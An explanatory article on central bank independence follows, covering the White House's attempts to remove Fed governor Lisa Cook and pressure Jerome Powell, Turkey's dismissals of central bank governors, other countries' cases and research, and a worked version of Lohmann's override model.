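Trump acted on the footnote on 9 October 2026, when the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate Cook and recommend whether there was cause to remove her. The name seems to come from the *Cook* opinion, which mentions in passing that President William Howard Taft convened such a committee before deciding whether to dismiss two customs officials. Roberts cited Taft's committee as an example of doing more than the law requires.

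The committee planned a hearing for 5 November. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that Cook would be at meetings in Europe that day and could not appear until after the Fed's meeting on 8–9 December. Rugaber reported that Lowell also called the committee "demonstrably biased". The White House moved the hearing to 14 December.

On 16 November Lowell wrote that Cook would not attend the hearing under the current terms. According to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), she would reconsider if the White House changed the committee's members and gave her time to study the evidence and prepare a response. Lowell objected in particular to Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, who he said had prejudged the case. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* quotes Lowell as saying that Cook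 has "no legal obligation" to appear.

The White House can make a respectable case that the process is fair. The Supreme Court asked only for an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Cook has had more than nine weeks between the committee's creation and her formal hearing date, and a postponement that met her scheduling objection. The Court did not require a neutral panel, and could not easily have done so, because the law gives the decision to the president, who will usually have made the accusation or believed it. If a president's stated opinion disqualified the process, no president could remove a governor after accusing her in public. Cook can also go to court afterwards, before judges whom Trump can't dismiss.

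Cook's side also has a good case. Trump announced his conclusion in August 2025 and has tried to remove her ever since. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports her lawyers' view that the committee's outcome is predetermined. A hearing should be able to change the decision, and there is little sign that this one could. If she has not had enough time with the evidence, as Lowell implies, the process may fail even the Court's modest test. The Court also told judges to look out for pretext, and her lawyers could later cite the presence of the president's own adviser on the panel as evidence of it.

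The complaint about evidence is stronger than the complaint about bias, because the Court expressly required an explanation of the evidence. The bias complaint may be more useful for challenging whether the stated cause is genuine than for challenging the hearing.

Staying away is also risky, because a judge may decide that Cook had her opportunity and chose not to use it. Without her, the committee's record would contain mostly the government's evidence, and the courts have said they will give the president some deference. She could reduce this risk by answering in writing. Attending has drawbacks too. Anything she says could help a prosecutor, and Lowell argues that taking part in an unfair process would itself damage the Fed's independence.

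On 5 December 2026, more than fifteen months after Trump's letter, Cook was still a governor and the hearing was nine days away. If the committee recommends removal and Trump acts on it, she will probably ask for a new injunction. The courts would then have to decide for the first time whether the alleged conduct is sufficient cause to remove her.

### The pressure on Jerome Powell

Trump made Powell the Fed's chair in 2018 and soon regretted it. On 17 April 2025 he wrote that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough", and four days later he called him "a major loser". After share prices fell sharply, Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In July news organisations reported that he had discussed firing Powell with Republican members of Congress. Trump called a dismissal highly unlikely, "unless he has to leave for fraud".

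That condition gives a president who wants to dismiss an official over interest rates a reason to look for misconduct instead, as a way around the law. The administration had been criticising the cost of renovating two of the Fed's office buildings, which had risen to about $2.5 billion. Powell had answered questions about the project before a Senate committee in June.

On 11 January 2026 Powell said in a video that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas, which demand evidence for a possible criminal case. He said the department had also threatened to indict him over that testimony, and that the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. Trump denied knowing about the investigation.

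The investigation soon obstructed Trump's own plan to replace Powell as chair. Powell's term was due to end in May, and on 30 January Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed him. But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, had said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the case was resolved. Republicans held 13 of the 24 seats on the committee considering the nomination, so if every Democrat also voted no, Tillis could produce a tie and hold up the nomination.

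In March, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, threw out the subpoenas. He found that their main purpose was to pressure Powell into lowering rates or resigning. Prosecutors closed the case in April and left the review of the building costs to the Fed's own inspector general. Tillis then dropped his opposition, and the Senate confirmed Warsh in May.

Powell decided to stay on the Board after his term as chair, although former chairs nearly always leave. His separate term as a governor runs until January 2028. Warsh therefore needed another seat and took that of Stephen Miran, whom Trump had appointed the previous year. Because Warsh replaced another Trump appointee, the president got a new chair but no extra vote. Powell might well have left if nobody had investigated him, and Trump could then have filled his seat and gained a majority of the Board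 without removing Cook.

By then, a year of threats, a dismissal letter and a criminal investigation had removed neither official. The for-cause rule was only part of the reason. The investigation of Powell failed because a judge examined its purpose and one senator from the president's own party could block a nomination. The result could have been different with a more compliant Senate or an official who had something to hide.

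### What markets and interest rates did

Investors reacted less than many economists had predicted.

| Trading day | News | S&P 500 share index | Other markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2025 | Trump calls Powell "a major loser" | −2.4% | Dollar falls to a three-year low |
| 16 July 2025 | Reports that Trump may soon dismiss Powell, which he plays down | +0.3% | Long-term bond yields jump, then fall back |
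| 26 August 2025 | First trading day after the letter to Cook | +0.4% | Two-year yields fall, thirty-year yields rise slightly |
| 12 January 2026 | First trading day after Powell reveals the subpoenas | +0.2% | Gold rises about 2% to a record |
| 30 January 2026 | Trump chooses Warsh | −0.4% | Gold falls about 9% |

The largest fall in share prices is the hardest to interpret, because investors were also worried about Trump's new tariffs in April 2025. The bond market's response to the Cook letter was small but fits the theory best. Two-year yields depend mostly on what the Fed will do soon, while thirty-year yields also reflect inflation far in the future. If investors foresaw lower rates now and more inflation later, one would expect two-year yields to fall and thirty-year yields to rise. Gold fell after Trump chose Warsh, which suggests some relief, since investors thought him more hostile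 to inflation than other candidates. But gold had risen so steeply that month that a correction was likely anyway.

Markets may have stayed calm because investors expected the courts or the Senate to stop Trump, as eventually happened, rather than because they thought independence unimportant. The July episode supports this reading, because shares fell when dismissal looked imminent and recovered within about an hour, once Trump had played it down.

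Trump wanted the Fed's policy rate at about 1%. The Fed kept it at 4.25–4.5% until September 2025, then cut it by a quarter of a percentage point at each of three meetings, to 3.5–3.75% in December. It held the rate there through Powell's last meeting as chair in April 2026.

The cuts look like a response to the economy more than to the threats. Hiring had weakened sharply over the summer of 2025, and Powell signalled the first cut on 22 August, three days before the letter to Cook. Cook voted for all three cuts. The pressure could still have made some officials readier to cut, or more reluctant for fear of seeming to obey, and we can't tell from the votes which effect it had. But when Powell's time as chair ended, the rate was more than two percentage points above the level Trump had demanded, and replacing Cook alone would not have changed any of those decisions.

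## What happens when a government does remove its central bank governor?

Donald Trump has so far failed to remove Lisa Cook or Jerome Powell. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation was about 16% at the time of the first dismissal and passed 85% in October 2022. Removals in other countries have seldom gone so badly, and investors welcomed a few of them.

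### How Turkey's president got the power

After a banking crisis in 2001, Turkey gave its central bank the freedom to set interest rates. The cabinet appointed the governor for five years, and Articles 27 and 28 of the central bank law allowed early removal only on narrow grounds, such as running a business on the side.

On 9 July 2018 Erdoğan began a new term under a constitution that moved executive power from the cabinet to the president. That day the government removed the central bank governor's five-year term from the law and dropped a rule that deputy governors needed ten years' experience, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018). It made both changes in a decree that adapted many laws to the new system, so no minister had to defend either change in a debate.

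Lawyers could still dispute whether the president was free to dismiss a governor early. After he first did so, the campaign group Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim complained that he had put his own decrees above the central bank law. By then the law protected the bank rather poorly. Demiralp Yılankaya and Demiralp Cuda (2019), in *Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey*, found that the bank had given in to growing government pressure over the previous decade.

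### Three dismissals

In September 2018, after the lira had fallen by about 30%, Governor Murat Çetinkaya raised the policy rate by 6.25 percentage points to 24%, where it stayed. Erdoğan wanted cuts because he believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists think. He dismissed Çetinkaya by decree on 6 July 2019. The decree gave no reason, according to DW's *Turkey's central bank chief gets the push* (2019). Al-Monitor's *Turkish central bank suffers big credibility loss* (2019) reported that Erdoğan later said publicly that the governor had refused to heed his demands.

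The lira lost only about 2%. The new governor, Çetinkaya's deputy Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020. Inflation at first fell below 9%, mainly because the price rises after the 2018 currency crash had dropped out of the annual comparison, and for a few months Erdoğan's theory seemed to work.

By November 2020 the lira had lost 30% of its value that year and stood at a record low. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal after 16 months in office and appointed a former finance minister, Naci Ağbal. This time the lira rose, by about 5% on the next trading day. The serving finance minister, Erdoğan's son-in-law, had resigned the same weekend, so investors were reacting to two departures. They expected higher interest rates, and Ağbal raised the policy rate by 8.75 percentage points in four months.

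He last raised interest rates, to 19%, on 18 March 2021. Erdoğan dismissed him just over a day later, according to Central Banking's *Turkish president fires third central bank governor in a row*. The replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party who had criticised the rate increases in a newspaper column. Al-Monitor's *Turkish lira volatile after central bank deputy head removed* (2021) reported that the lira fell 13% over the next ten days. Erdoğan then also removed a deputy governor.

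| Change of governor | Policy rate at the time | Latest annual inflation | First move of the lira | What the new governor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, Çetinkaya to Uysal | 24% | 15.7% | −2% | Cut to 8.25% by May 2020 |
| November 2020, Uysal to Ağbal | 10.25% | 11.9% | About +5% | Raised to 19% by March 2021 |
| March 2021, Ağbal to Kavcıoğlu | 19% | 15.6% | −13% | Cut to 14% by December 2021 and 8.5% by February 2023 |
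| June 2023, Kavcıoğlu to Hafize Gaye Erkan | 8.5% | 39.6% | Went on falling | Raised to 45% by January 2024 |

Investors seem to have cared less about the dismissals themselves than about where they expected interest rates to go. The president used the same power to dismiss governors in November 2020 and March 2021, but the currency moved in opposite directions.

### What the cuts did

Kavcıoğlu left the rate at 19% for six months, then cut it to 14% between September and December 2021 while inflation was rising. The lira had traded at about 7.2 to the dollar before Ağbal's dismissal, and in December it briefly weakened past 18. Imports became far more expensive, and inflation reached 36% that month and 85.5% in October 2022. Someone who borrowed 100 lira at the policy rate of 16% in October 2021 owed 116 lira a year later, which bought only what 63 lira had bought at the start. Loans on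 such terms benefited borrowers at the expense of anyone who held lira savings.

Inflation rose almost everywhere in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine, but it peaked at about 9% in the United States and under 11% in the euro area. Most of the gap between those peaks and Turkey's must have a Turkish cause, and the obvious candidate is cutting rates while inflation was rising. How much the dismissals contributed is less clear. Uysal had been cutting rates long before Ağbal arrived, and a more pliable governor might have done the same without any dismissals. The dismissal with the clearest effect was in March 2021, when Erdoğan removed Ağbal, who was tightening policy, and the tightening stopped.

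Erdoğan himself suffered surprisingly little. Turkey's economy grew by more than 11% in 2021 and more than 5% in 2022, and he won re-election in May 2023. He changed course only after the election, when he brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a finance minister whom investors trusted, and made Erkan, a former banker in the United States, governor. The bank raised its rate in steps from 8.5% to 45%.

Erkan left in February 2024, after a newspaper reported that her father had been interfering in the bank's work, which the bank denied. She had announced her resignation, but the official gazette recorded a removal under the decree on senior appointments, as SteelRadar's *Fatih Karahan became the President of the Central Bank* noted. Her successor, Karahan, raised the policy rate to 50% in March. Inflation peaked at 75% in May 2024 and had fallen to about 33% by October 2025, when the policy rate was 39.5%.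 Both were higher than at the first dismissal, Çetinkaya's, more than six years earlier.

The governor's legal protection has recovered less than the interest rate. In June 2024 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the president's authority to dismiss governors early, Business Recorder reported, with effect in twelve months so that parliament could legislate. The court objected to the use of a decree. Many provisions of the 2018 decree went beyond what parliament had authorised the government to change that way, according to the Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024). Parliament could presumably give the president the same power by an ordinary law.

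Central Banking's *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals* reported that a presidential adviser immediately said Erdoğan could still sack governors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister* reported the justice minister's argument that the constitution itself lets the president appoint senior officials. TRT World has since reported that Erdoğan appointed two more deputy governors by decree. Karahan was still governor at the end of 2025, but his high interest rates have lasted because the president currently tolerates them.

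### Other ways to remove a governor

**Argentina, 2010.** In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered the central bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its foreign currency reserves to pay government debt. The governor, Martín Redrado, stalled, and on 7 January she dismissed him by emergency decree. She had not first consulted a committee of Congress, as the law required, so a judge reinstated him the next day. He resigned three weeks later, and the government got the reserves that year under a more cooperative successor. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024) describes how a new charter in 2012 gave the bank goals besides stable prices and ended the rule that reserves must back the currency, which made it easier for the government to borrow them.

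**Nigeria, 2014 and 2023.** The president of Nigeria may remove the central bank governor only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The law does not mention suspension. In February 2014, President Goodluck Jonathan suspended Governor Lamido Sanusi for "financial recklessness" while Sanusi was accusing the state oil company of failing to hand over $20 billion. The naira fell to a record low. Sanusi's term was due to end in June, so the suspension effectively removed him without a Senate vote.

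In June 2023 Nigeria's new president, Bola Tinubu, suspended Sanusi's successor, Godwin Emefiele, and the security service arrested Emefiele. Investors had long disliked his system of multiple exchange rates, and Nigerian share and bond prices rose. But inflation also rose, from 22% to more than 34% by the end of 2024, largely because the central bank let the naira fall and the government ended a fuel subsidy.

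**Iceland, 2009.** Iceland's three largest banks had collapsed in October 2008, and many people blamed the central bank's chief governor, Davíð Oddsson, a former prime minister. A new government took office on 1 February and asked him to resign, but he refused. On 26 February parliament abolished his post by passing a law that replaced the bank's three governors with a single governor and a monetary policy committee. Canada's Senate had blocked a similar attempt to remove James Coyne in 1961, but Iceland's parliament has only one chamber. The country was under capital controls, so the exchange rate gives little idea of what investors thought. The new law arguably improved the bank's design by having a committee make the decisions instead of a politician.

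**Bangladesh, 2026.** The government that won the election in early 2026 replaced the central bank governor, Ahsan Mansur, whose term ran to August 2028. Mansur had kept interest rates high to bring down inflation. The finance minister did not allege misconduct. The Daily Star quotes him as saying that the new government "has many programmes and priorities" and that the change was part of these. The new governor, Mostaqur Rahman, is a businessman who had sat on the ruling party's election committee. His appointment unsettled markets, according to The Wire's *The Problematic Signal Behind Bangladesh's Central Bank Shake-Up*. It is too early to judge the effect on inflation.

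Redrado and Sanusi were both legally protected by giving the legislature a role in their removal, but both were gone before the legislature had exercised that role. A judge delayed Redrado's departure by three weeks. These protections might still have discouraged other presidents from trying to remove a governor, but a list of removals would not show that.

### Latvia, where the protection held

Ilmārs Rimšēvičs had been governor of Latvia's central bank since 2001 and, because Latvia uses the euro, also sat on the European Central Bank's Governing Council. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office detained him on suspicion of taking bribes to help a commercial bank, Trasta Komercbanka. It released him on bail and barred him from doing his job.

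Article 14.2 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks allows a country to relieve its governor from office only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the European Central Bank can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. Both did, the first time anyone had used the procedure. The Court had to settle three points in its ruling of 26 February 2019:

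1. **Does a suspension count?** Latvia argued that Rimšēvičs was still governor. The Court held that a temporary ban also relieves a governor from office. Otherwise a government could put pressure on its governor with one suspension after another.
2. **What can the Court do about it?** Normally it declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to put things right. Here it annulled the Latvian decision directly. Costa (2019) describes how it relied on both the wording and the purpose of Article 14.2. Neither the European Central Bank nor the Court's own adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed going so far.
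3. **How much proof does a country need?** The Court did not ask for a conviction, and said it was not trying the criminal case. It asked for sufficient indications that the governor had committed serious misconduct. Latvia supplied no such evidence, so the ban fell.

Nigeria's law has the gap that the first point closed, because the Senate's role in removing a governor does not clearly extend to suspensions. A Nigerian court could have closed it in the same way, by reading that role as covering suspensions too, but none did so in time to help Sanusi.

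Rimšēvičs went back to work and served until his term ended in December 2019, while the prosecution continued. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a governor's immunity under EU law covers only what he does in his official capacity. In December 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He said he would appeal.

The ruling put a man who was later convicted back in charge of a central bank for ten months, with a seat among the people who set interest rates for the euro area. That is a real drawback of strong protection. The Court's approach still seems right, because otherwise an unsupported accusation would be enough to remove any governor in the euro area, and Latvia could have avoided the result by showing some of its evidence. The US Supreme Court likewise left open whether Cook was guilty.

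Rimšēvičs had an advantage over the Turkish governors because the judges in his case sat in another country, outside the control of the government that wanted him gone, and ruled within about a year. Turkey's Constitutional Court published its ruling on the 2018 decree nearly six years after the government issued it.

### Do removals cause inflation, or does inflation cause removals?

Economists compare countries to estimate how much harm removals do in general, because individual cases can't show this. They have done so since 1992, when Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published measures of central bank independence for 72 countries. The three scored each country's law and counted how often the governor changed, on the theory that a bank whose governor leaves every year or two is unlikely to be independent, even if the law protects it. More protective laws went with lower inflation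 in rich countries but made no visible difference in developing countries, where high turnover went with high inflation.

Turnover is a crude measure because it counts a retirement the same as a sacking, and a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. The larger problem is that high inflation may cause turnover rather than result from it. A government facing 50% inflation has good reason to replace its governor, even if only to shift the blame.

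In *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 to estimate the probability that a governor would leave in a given year. The probability rose with inflation, political instability and elections, and as the governor's legal term ran out. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer helped to explain inflation differences between countries. They concluded that turnover is a poor measure of central bank independence.

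Their later study, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), looked only at governors who left before the end of their legal term. Political instability and elections again made a departure more likely, as did high private lending relative to the size of the economy. Inflation is not among these factors, so it may matter more for whether a government renews a governor's term than for whether it cuts the term short.

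In 2011, the economists Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu found that inflation rose after governments removed central bank governors early and after governments installed their allies, but not after routine changes at the end of a term.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It examines 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, using news reports from the time to class a change as political if the government wanted a different policy or a loyal governor. Fifty of the changes (38%) were political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest. In four countries at least three-quarters of the changes were political, while in eleven none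 were. The strength of a country's central bank law was almost unrelated to its share of political changes.

To deal with reverse causation, Bolhuis and colleagues compared the two years after each political change with the same period in countries that had no change of governor around that time. They adjusted for the previous three months of inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. Before the political changes, inflation and interest rates had moved much as they did elsewhere, which makes it less likely that rising inflation prompted the removals. After the political changes, but not after routine ones, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster.

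The results were much worse when the new governor was "unorthodox", for example willing to finance the government or ignore an inflation target. Forecasters then raised their long-term inflation expectations by about one percentage point within two years. When a political change brought in a conventional governor, long-term expectations did not change. Turkey in November 2020 fits this pattern, since Ağbal was appointed after a political dismissal and his appointment initially strengthened the lira.

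The distinction is imperfect. Bolhuis and colleagues judged whether a governor was unorthodox from news covering the whole term, so they may have labelled some governors unorthodox partly for letting inflation rise. The estimates also have wide margins of error, and exchange rates were already moving before the removals, which makes the effect on currencies hard to isolate. Classifying the removals takes judgement too. Business Recorder counted Erkan among five governors whom Erdoğan had fired in five years, while Bolhuis and colleagues treated her exit as the result of a personal scandal.

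Even so, the growth result helps explain why governments remove their governors. A removal seems to raise growth for a year or two, which may be all that a president facing an election wants.

### Appointments and pressure

A government that can choose the governor has less need to dismiss one. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, when many countries strengthened their central bank laws. It rates how independent each new governor seemed at the time, using the governor's career and personal ties, press coverage, and a survey answered by 262 academic economists.

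The reforms failed to make governors more independent of the governments that appointed them. In countries that gave the bank control of interest rates, rules meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues think governments used appointments to regain the influence they had given up by law. The pattern was weaker in countries that were trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, where outsiders were watching.

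Inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower under a governor who scored one standard deviation higher on independence, a typical gap between governors. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the causation could run the other way, because governments in financial trouble may be keener to appoint their friends. They partly address this by looking at the days around each announcement. Government bonds gained an extra 0.12% when the appointee was one standard deviation more independent. The gain is small, but investors can't have been reacting to inflation that had not happened yet.

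Political pressure is harder to count, since much of it happens in private. Binder searched the regular country reports of two business intelligence firms for signs of it at 118 central banks in each quarter from 2010 to 2019. About 39% of the banks faced reported pressure at least once, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. The share was 6% in an average quarter and peaked at 14% in early 2019. Pressure was more common under nationalist governments and less common in countries with strong checks and balances.

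Legal protection made almost no difference to how often a bank came under pressure. Turkey's law scored 0.9 out of 1, higher than about 90% of countries' laws, yet its central bank faced reported pressure in 60% of quarters. Formal cuts to a bank's legal independence were much rarer than this pressure, affecting about 1.5% of central banks a year between 2010 and 2012.

Binder also found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. One explanation is that the pressure itself damages the bank's credibility. But reverse causation is a problem here too. If a central bank raises interest rates because it expects inflation, and politicians complain about the increase, inflation can follow the complaints without being caused by them.

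## How can an override power that is never used still change policy?

A government can benefit considerably from an override it never uses, as long as the central bank believes the government might use it. In a 1992 model by the political economist Susanne Lohmann, the bank can tell when the government is about to overrule it, and changes policy just enough to prevent that. The government then never overrides the bank, but policy still differs from what the bank would have chosen on its own.

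### A bank that knows how far it can go

Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It also fixes the cost of override, C, which covers everything it would lose by using the power.
2. Firms and workers agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ.
3. A shock, ε, raises or lowers the economy's output. The bank and the government both see it.
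4. The bank chooses inflation, π. (Real banks choose an interest rate, but the model skips that step.)
5. The government either accepts the bank's choice or pays C and sets inflation itself.

In a simplified version, the government's loss is:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k)²

Output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, is π − πᵉ + ε. It rises when inflation is higher than people expected, as in the inflation-bias argument. The government wants output to be k above normal and puts weight λ on reaching that level. The bank has the same loss function, but with a smaller weight, b, in place of λ.

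It helps to write X = πᵉ + k − ε. X is the inflation rate that would bring output exactly to the government's target, so a slump, which makes ε negative, raises it. The government's loss becomes π² + λ(π − X)², and its best choice is a compromise between zero and X:

πG = λX / (1 + λ)

Any other inflation rate costs the government an extra (1 + λ)(π − πG)². That is also what it would gain by overriding, so it overrides only if this amount is greater than C. The bank is therefore safe as long as it stays within a distance d of the government's preferred rate:

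d = √(C / (1 + λ))

In this example, λ = 1, b = 1/4 and C = 0.72, so d = 0.6. The government wants inflation of 0.5X and the bank wants 0.2X. Expected inflation is fixed for now.

| X | Government wants | Bank wants | Government's gain from overriding the bank's preferred rate | Bank sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.72 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.62 | 0.9% |
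| 5 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.50 | 1.9% |

At X = 1 the two sides disagree, but the government would gain only 0.18 from overriding and lose 0.72, so the bank sets the policy it prefers. At X = 5 the bank's preferred 1.0% would lead to an override, so it sets 1.9% instead, 0.6 points below what the government wants. The government's gain from overriding would then exactly equal its loss, and by assumption it does not override in a tie.

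The bank does better by its own standards if it gives way. Its loss is 6.0 at 1.9%, compared with 7.8 if the government stepped in and set 2.5%. By conceding 0.9 points, the bank avoids losing 1.5 points.

Even a banker who cared only about inflation and wanted 0% would set 1.9% at X = 5, because that figure depends only on what the government wants and what it would lose by overriding. The choice of governor matters in ordinary years, when the threat of override doesn't affect policy, but hardly matters in a deep slump, so long as the governor is tougher than the government.

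Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, point out that independence in Lohmann's model means the loss a government takes by overriding the bank, which is separate from how much the bank dislikes inflation. Economists sometimes treat independence and dislike of inflation as the same thing. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts themselves define independence as the weight the bank's preferences get when blended with society's. On that definition, a half-independent bank in the example would set inflation at about 0.29X whatever the shock, which is 0.29% in the ordinary year (X = 1) and 1.4% in the slump (X = 5). Lohmann's bank sets lower inflation in the ordinary year and higher inflation in the slump.

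The economist Alex Cukierman used Lohmann's idea to predict which countries would give their banks more independence, and a later study rejected his predictions. But according to Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, that study measured how strongly each country's law favoured low inflation, while the theory was about how much a government loses by overriding its bank.

### Why the cost should be neither zero nor unlimited

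If C = 0, the bank has to set 0.5X every time, which is what the government would have set itself. If C is unlimited, the bank sets 0.2X every time, even in a slump that both sides can see.

If expected inflation were fixed, the government would always prefer C = 0, because it would always get the rate it wanted. A positive C is useful only because people know what kind of bank they have when they form their expectations. Suppose k is 1, 90% of years have no shock, 5% have a slump that takes 4 points off output, and 5% have a boom that adds 4. If people know all this and expect the average inflation that results, the arrangements compare as follows. The last row shows a bank required by law to keep inflation at zero.

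| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a slump | Output in a slump | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% | −2.0% | 2.80 |
| C = 0.72 | 0.30% | 0.26% | 2.05% | −2.2% | 1.99 |
| Unlimited C | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.05% | −3.2% | 2.15 |
| Zero inflation always | 0% | 0% | 0% | −4.0% | 2.60 |

The intermediate cost gives the best result. Compared with a bank nobody can override, it raises expected inflation by only 0.05 points and makes the slump almost a point shallower. The government never incurs the 0.72 cost because the bank never gives it reason to override. For this banker, the best cost is about 0.3, just enough to keep the government from overriding the bank in an ordinary year.

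Lohmann's own result is more general. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and how difficult an override is, a tough banker it can feasibly override is better than either a tough banker it can't or a banker who shares society's preferences.

In the example, the government threatens the bank in booms to get tighter money, because it dislikes output above its target as much as output below it. This is unrealistic, since Binder found that real governments nearly always press for looser money. But the conclusion still holds if the government makes threats only in slumps, because its average loss is then 2.04, below the 2.15 it would average with a bank it cannot override.

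Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, see the British and New Zealand override clauses as attempts at Lohmann's solution. In Lohmann's model, the government faces the same penalty for an override every year, whereas Britain's "extreme economic circumstances" test is meant to make the penalty small in an emergency and very large otherwise. In the example, a perfect version of that test, with no penalty in slumps and booms and no overrides possible in ordinary years, would lower the average loss to 1.92, compared with 1.95 under a well-chosen fixed penalty. So a precise emergency test adds little here, and Mihov and Sibert think people are unlikely to agree on what counts as an emergency, which leaves an opportunistic government room to declare one.

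### Governments that want votes

So far the government has wanted what is good for society, but the threat of an override works just as well for worse purposes. Suppose an election is coming and ministers care more about jobs, so λ rises from 1 to 3. At X = 1 the government now wants 0.75% instead of 0.5%. It also loses more from any given gap between what it wants and what the bank sets, so the bank's safe distance shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.42. The bank therefore sets 0.33% instead of 0.2%. The economy hasn't changed, and journalists and opposition parties still have no override to point to.

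*A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) suggests that a government that cares about votes might appoint a tough central banker because a tough bank helps incumbents win. Voters in the model choose between an incumbent whose competence they can roughly judge and a challenger who might turn out better or much worse. A tough bank limits the inflation that a mediocre incumbent would otherwise cause. It also does less to cushion the economy against a bad challenger, so electing the challenger looks riskier.

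The same government still wants looser money before an election. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and voters who cannot see the pressure on the bank may credit the government with competence. In the model, voters expect this and are not fooled, but the government cannot stop trying. Dziuda and Pflueger therefore predict that a politician will appoint an inflation hawk and then pressure the hawk in private.

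Their evidence comes from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. Political leaders were 7.5 percentage points more likely to win re-election where the law's commitment to price stability was one standard deviation stronger. Re-election rates also rose more in the countries where the euro strengthened that commitment most. But much else changed with the euro, and Dziuda and Pflueger don't present the result as proof of cause. Their theory suggests that governments will pick bankers tougher than society needs. A tougher banker makes the threat of an override matter in smaller slumps. With the zero-inflation banker above, the threat starts to matter at X = 1.2 instead of X = 2.

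### What would bring a real override

Overrides never happen in Lohmann's model because the bank knows exactly what one would cost the government. Real banks have to guess. Suppose that at X = 5 the bank believes this cost, C, is 1.62 when it is really 0.72. The bank thinks it can go as far as 0.9 from the government's preferred rate without being overridden, so it sets 1.6%. The government would gain 1.62 by overriding and lose only 0.72, so it overrides.

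A bank can also make the opposite mistake. If it estimates C at 0.32, it will set 2.1% and concede 0.2 points that it could have kept. The public record won't show this mistake, because no override order is published and the bank will probably explain its decision by the state of the economy.

A sensible bank will sometimes be overridden too, if it is unsure when the override would be used. Going from 1.9% to 1.8% would lower its loss by about 0.2 if the decision stood and raise it by 1.8 if the decision were overridden, so the bank should expect to gain from the move whenever it puts the risk of an override below about 11%. If it keeps taking such chances, it will eventually be overridden. An official who dreads a public defeat would leave a wider margin, while one who would rather be overruled than seem to agree might leave none.

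Ministers may also gain from the fight itself, if their supporters enjoy seeing them stand up to unelected bankers. Suppose this is worth 0.5 to the government. Its net loss from an override is then only 0.22, and a bank that knows this will set 2.17% instead of 1.9%, a larger concession that still avoids an override.

The government uses the override only if the fight is worth more than 0.72 to it, or if the bank underestimates how much ministers want the fight. In the first case, no concession by the bank can prevent the override, because even getting the inflation rate they wanted would leave ministers without a fight. Such ministers would have a reason to ask for more than they really want.

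Finally, the two sides may disagree about the state of the economy. If X is 5 and the bank has set 1.9%, a government that wrongly believes X is 6 wants 3% and estimates that it would gain 2.42 by overriding the bank. Lohmann rules this out by assuming that everyone sees the shock. The Japanese dispute of August 2000 was closer to this than to a disagreement over goals, because the government and the bank disagreed about the strength of the recovery.

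### Who makes the government pay?

The argument depends on C, the cost of override, being real. Mihov and Sibert call it implausible that a government could precisely choose both the banker's preferences and this cost. The public also has to believe that the same ministers would step in during a disaster but hold back in an ordinary year.

The economist Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to break promises. Delegation is supposed to help because the government can't trust itself to keep inflation low, but it works only if that same government can be trusted to respect the delegation. If the government passes a law to deter overrides, it can later weaken that deterrent by changing the law.

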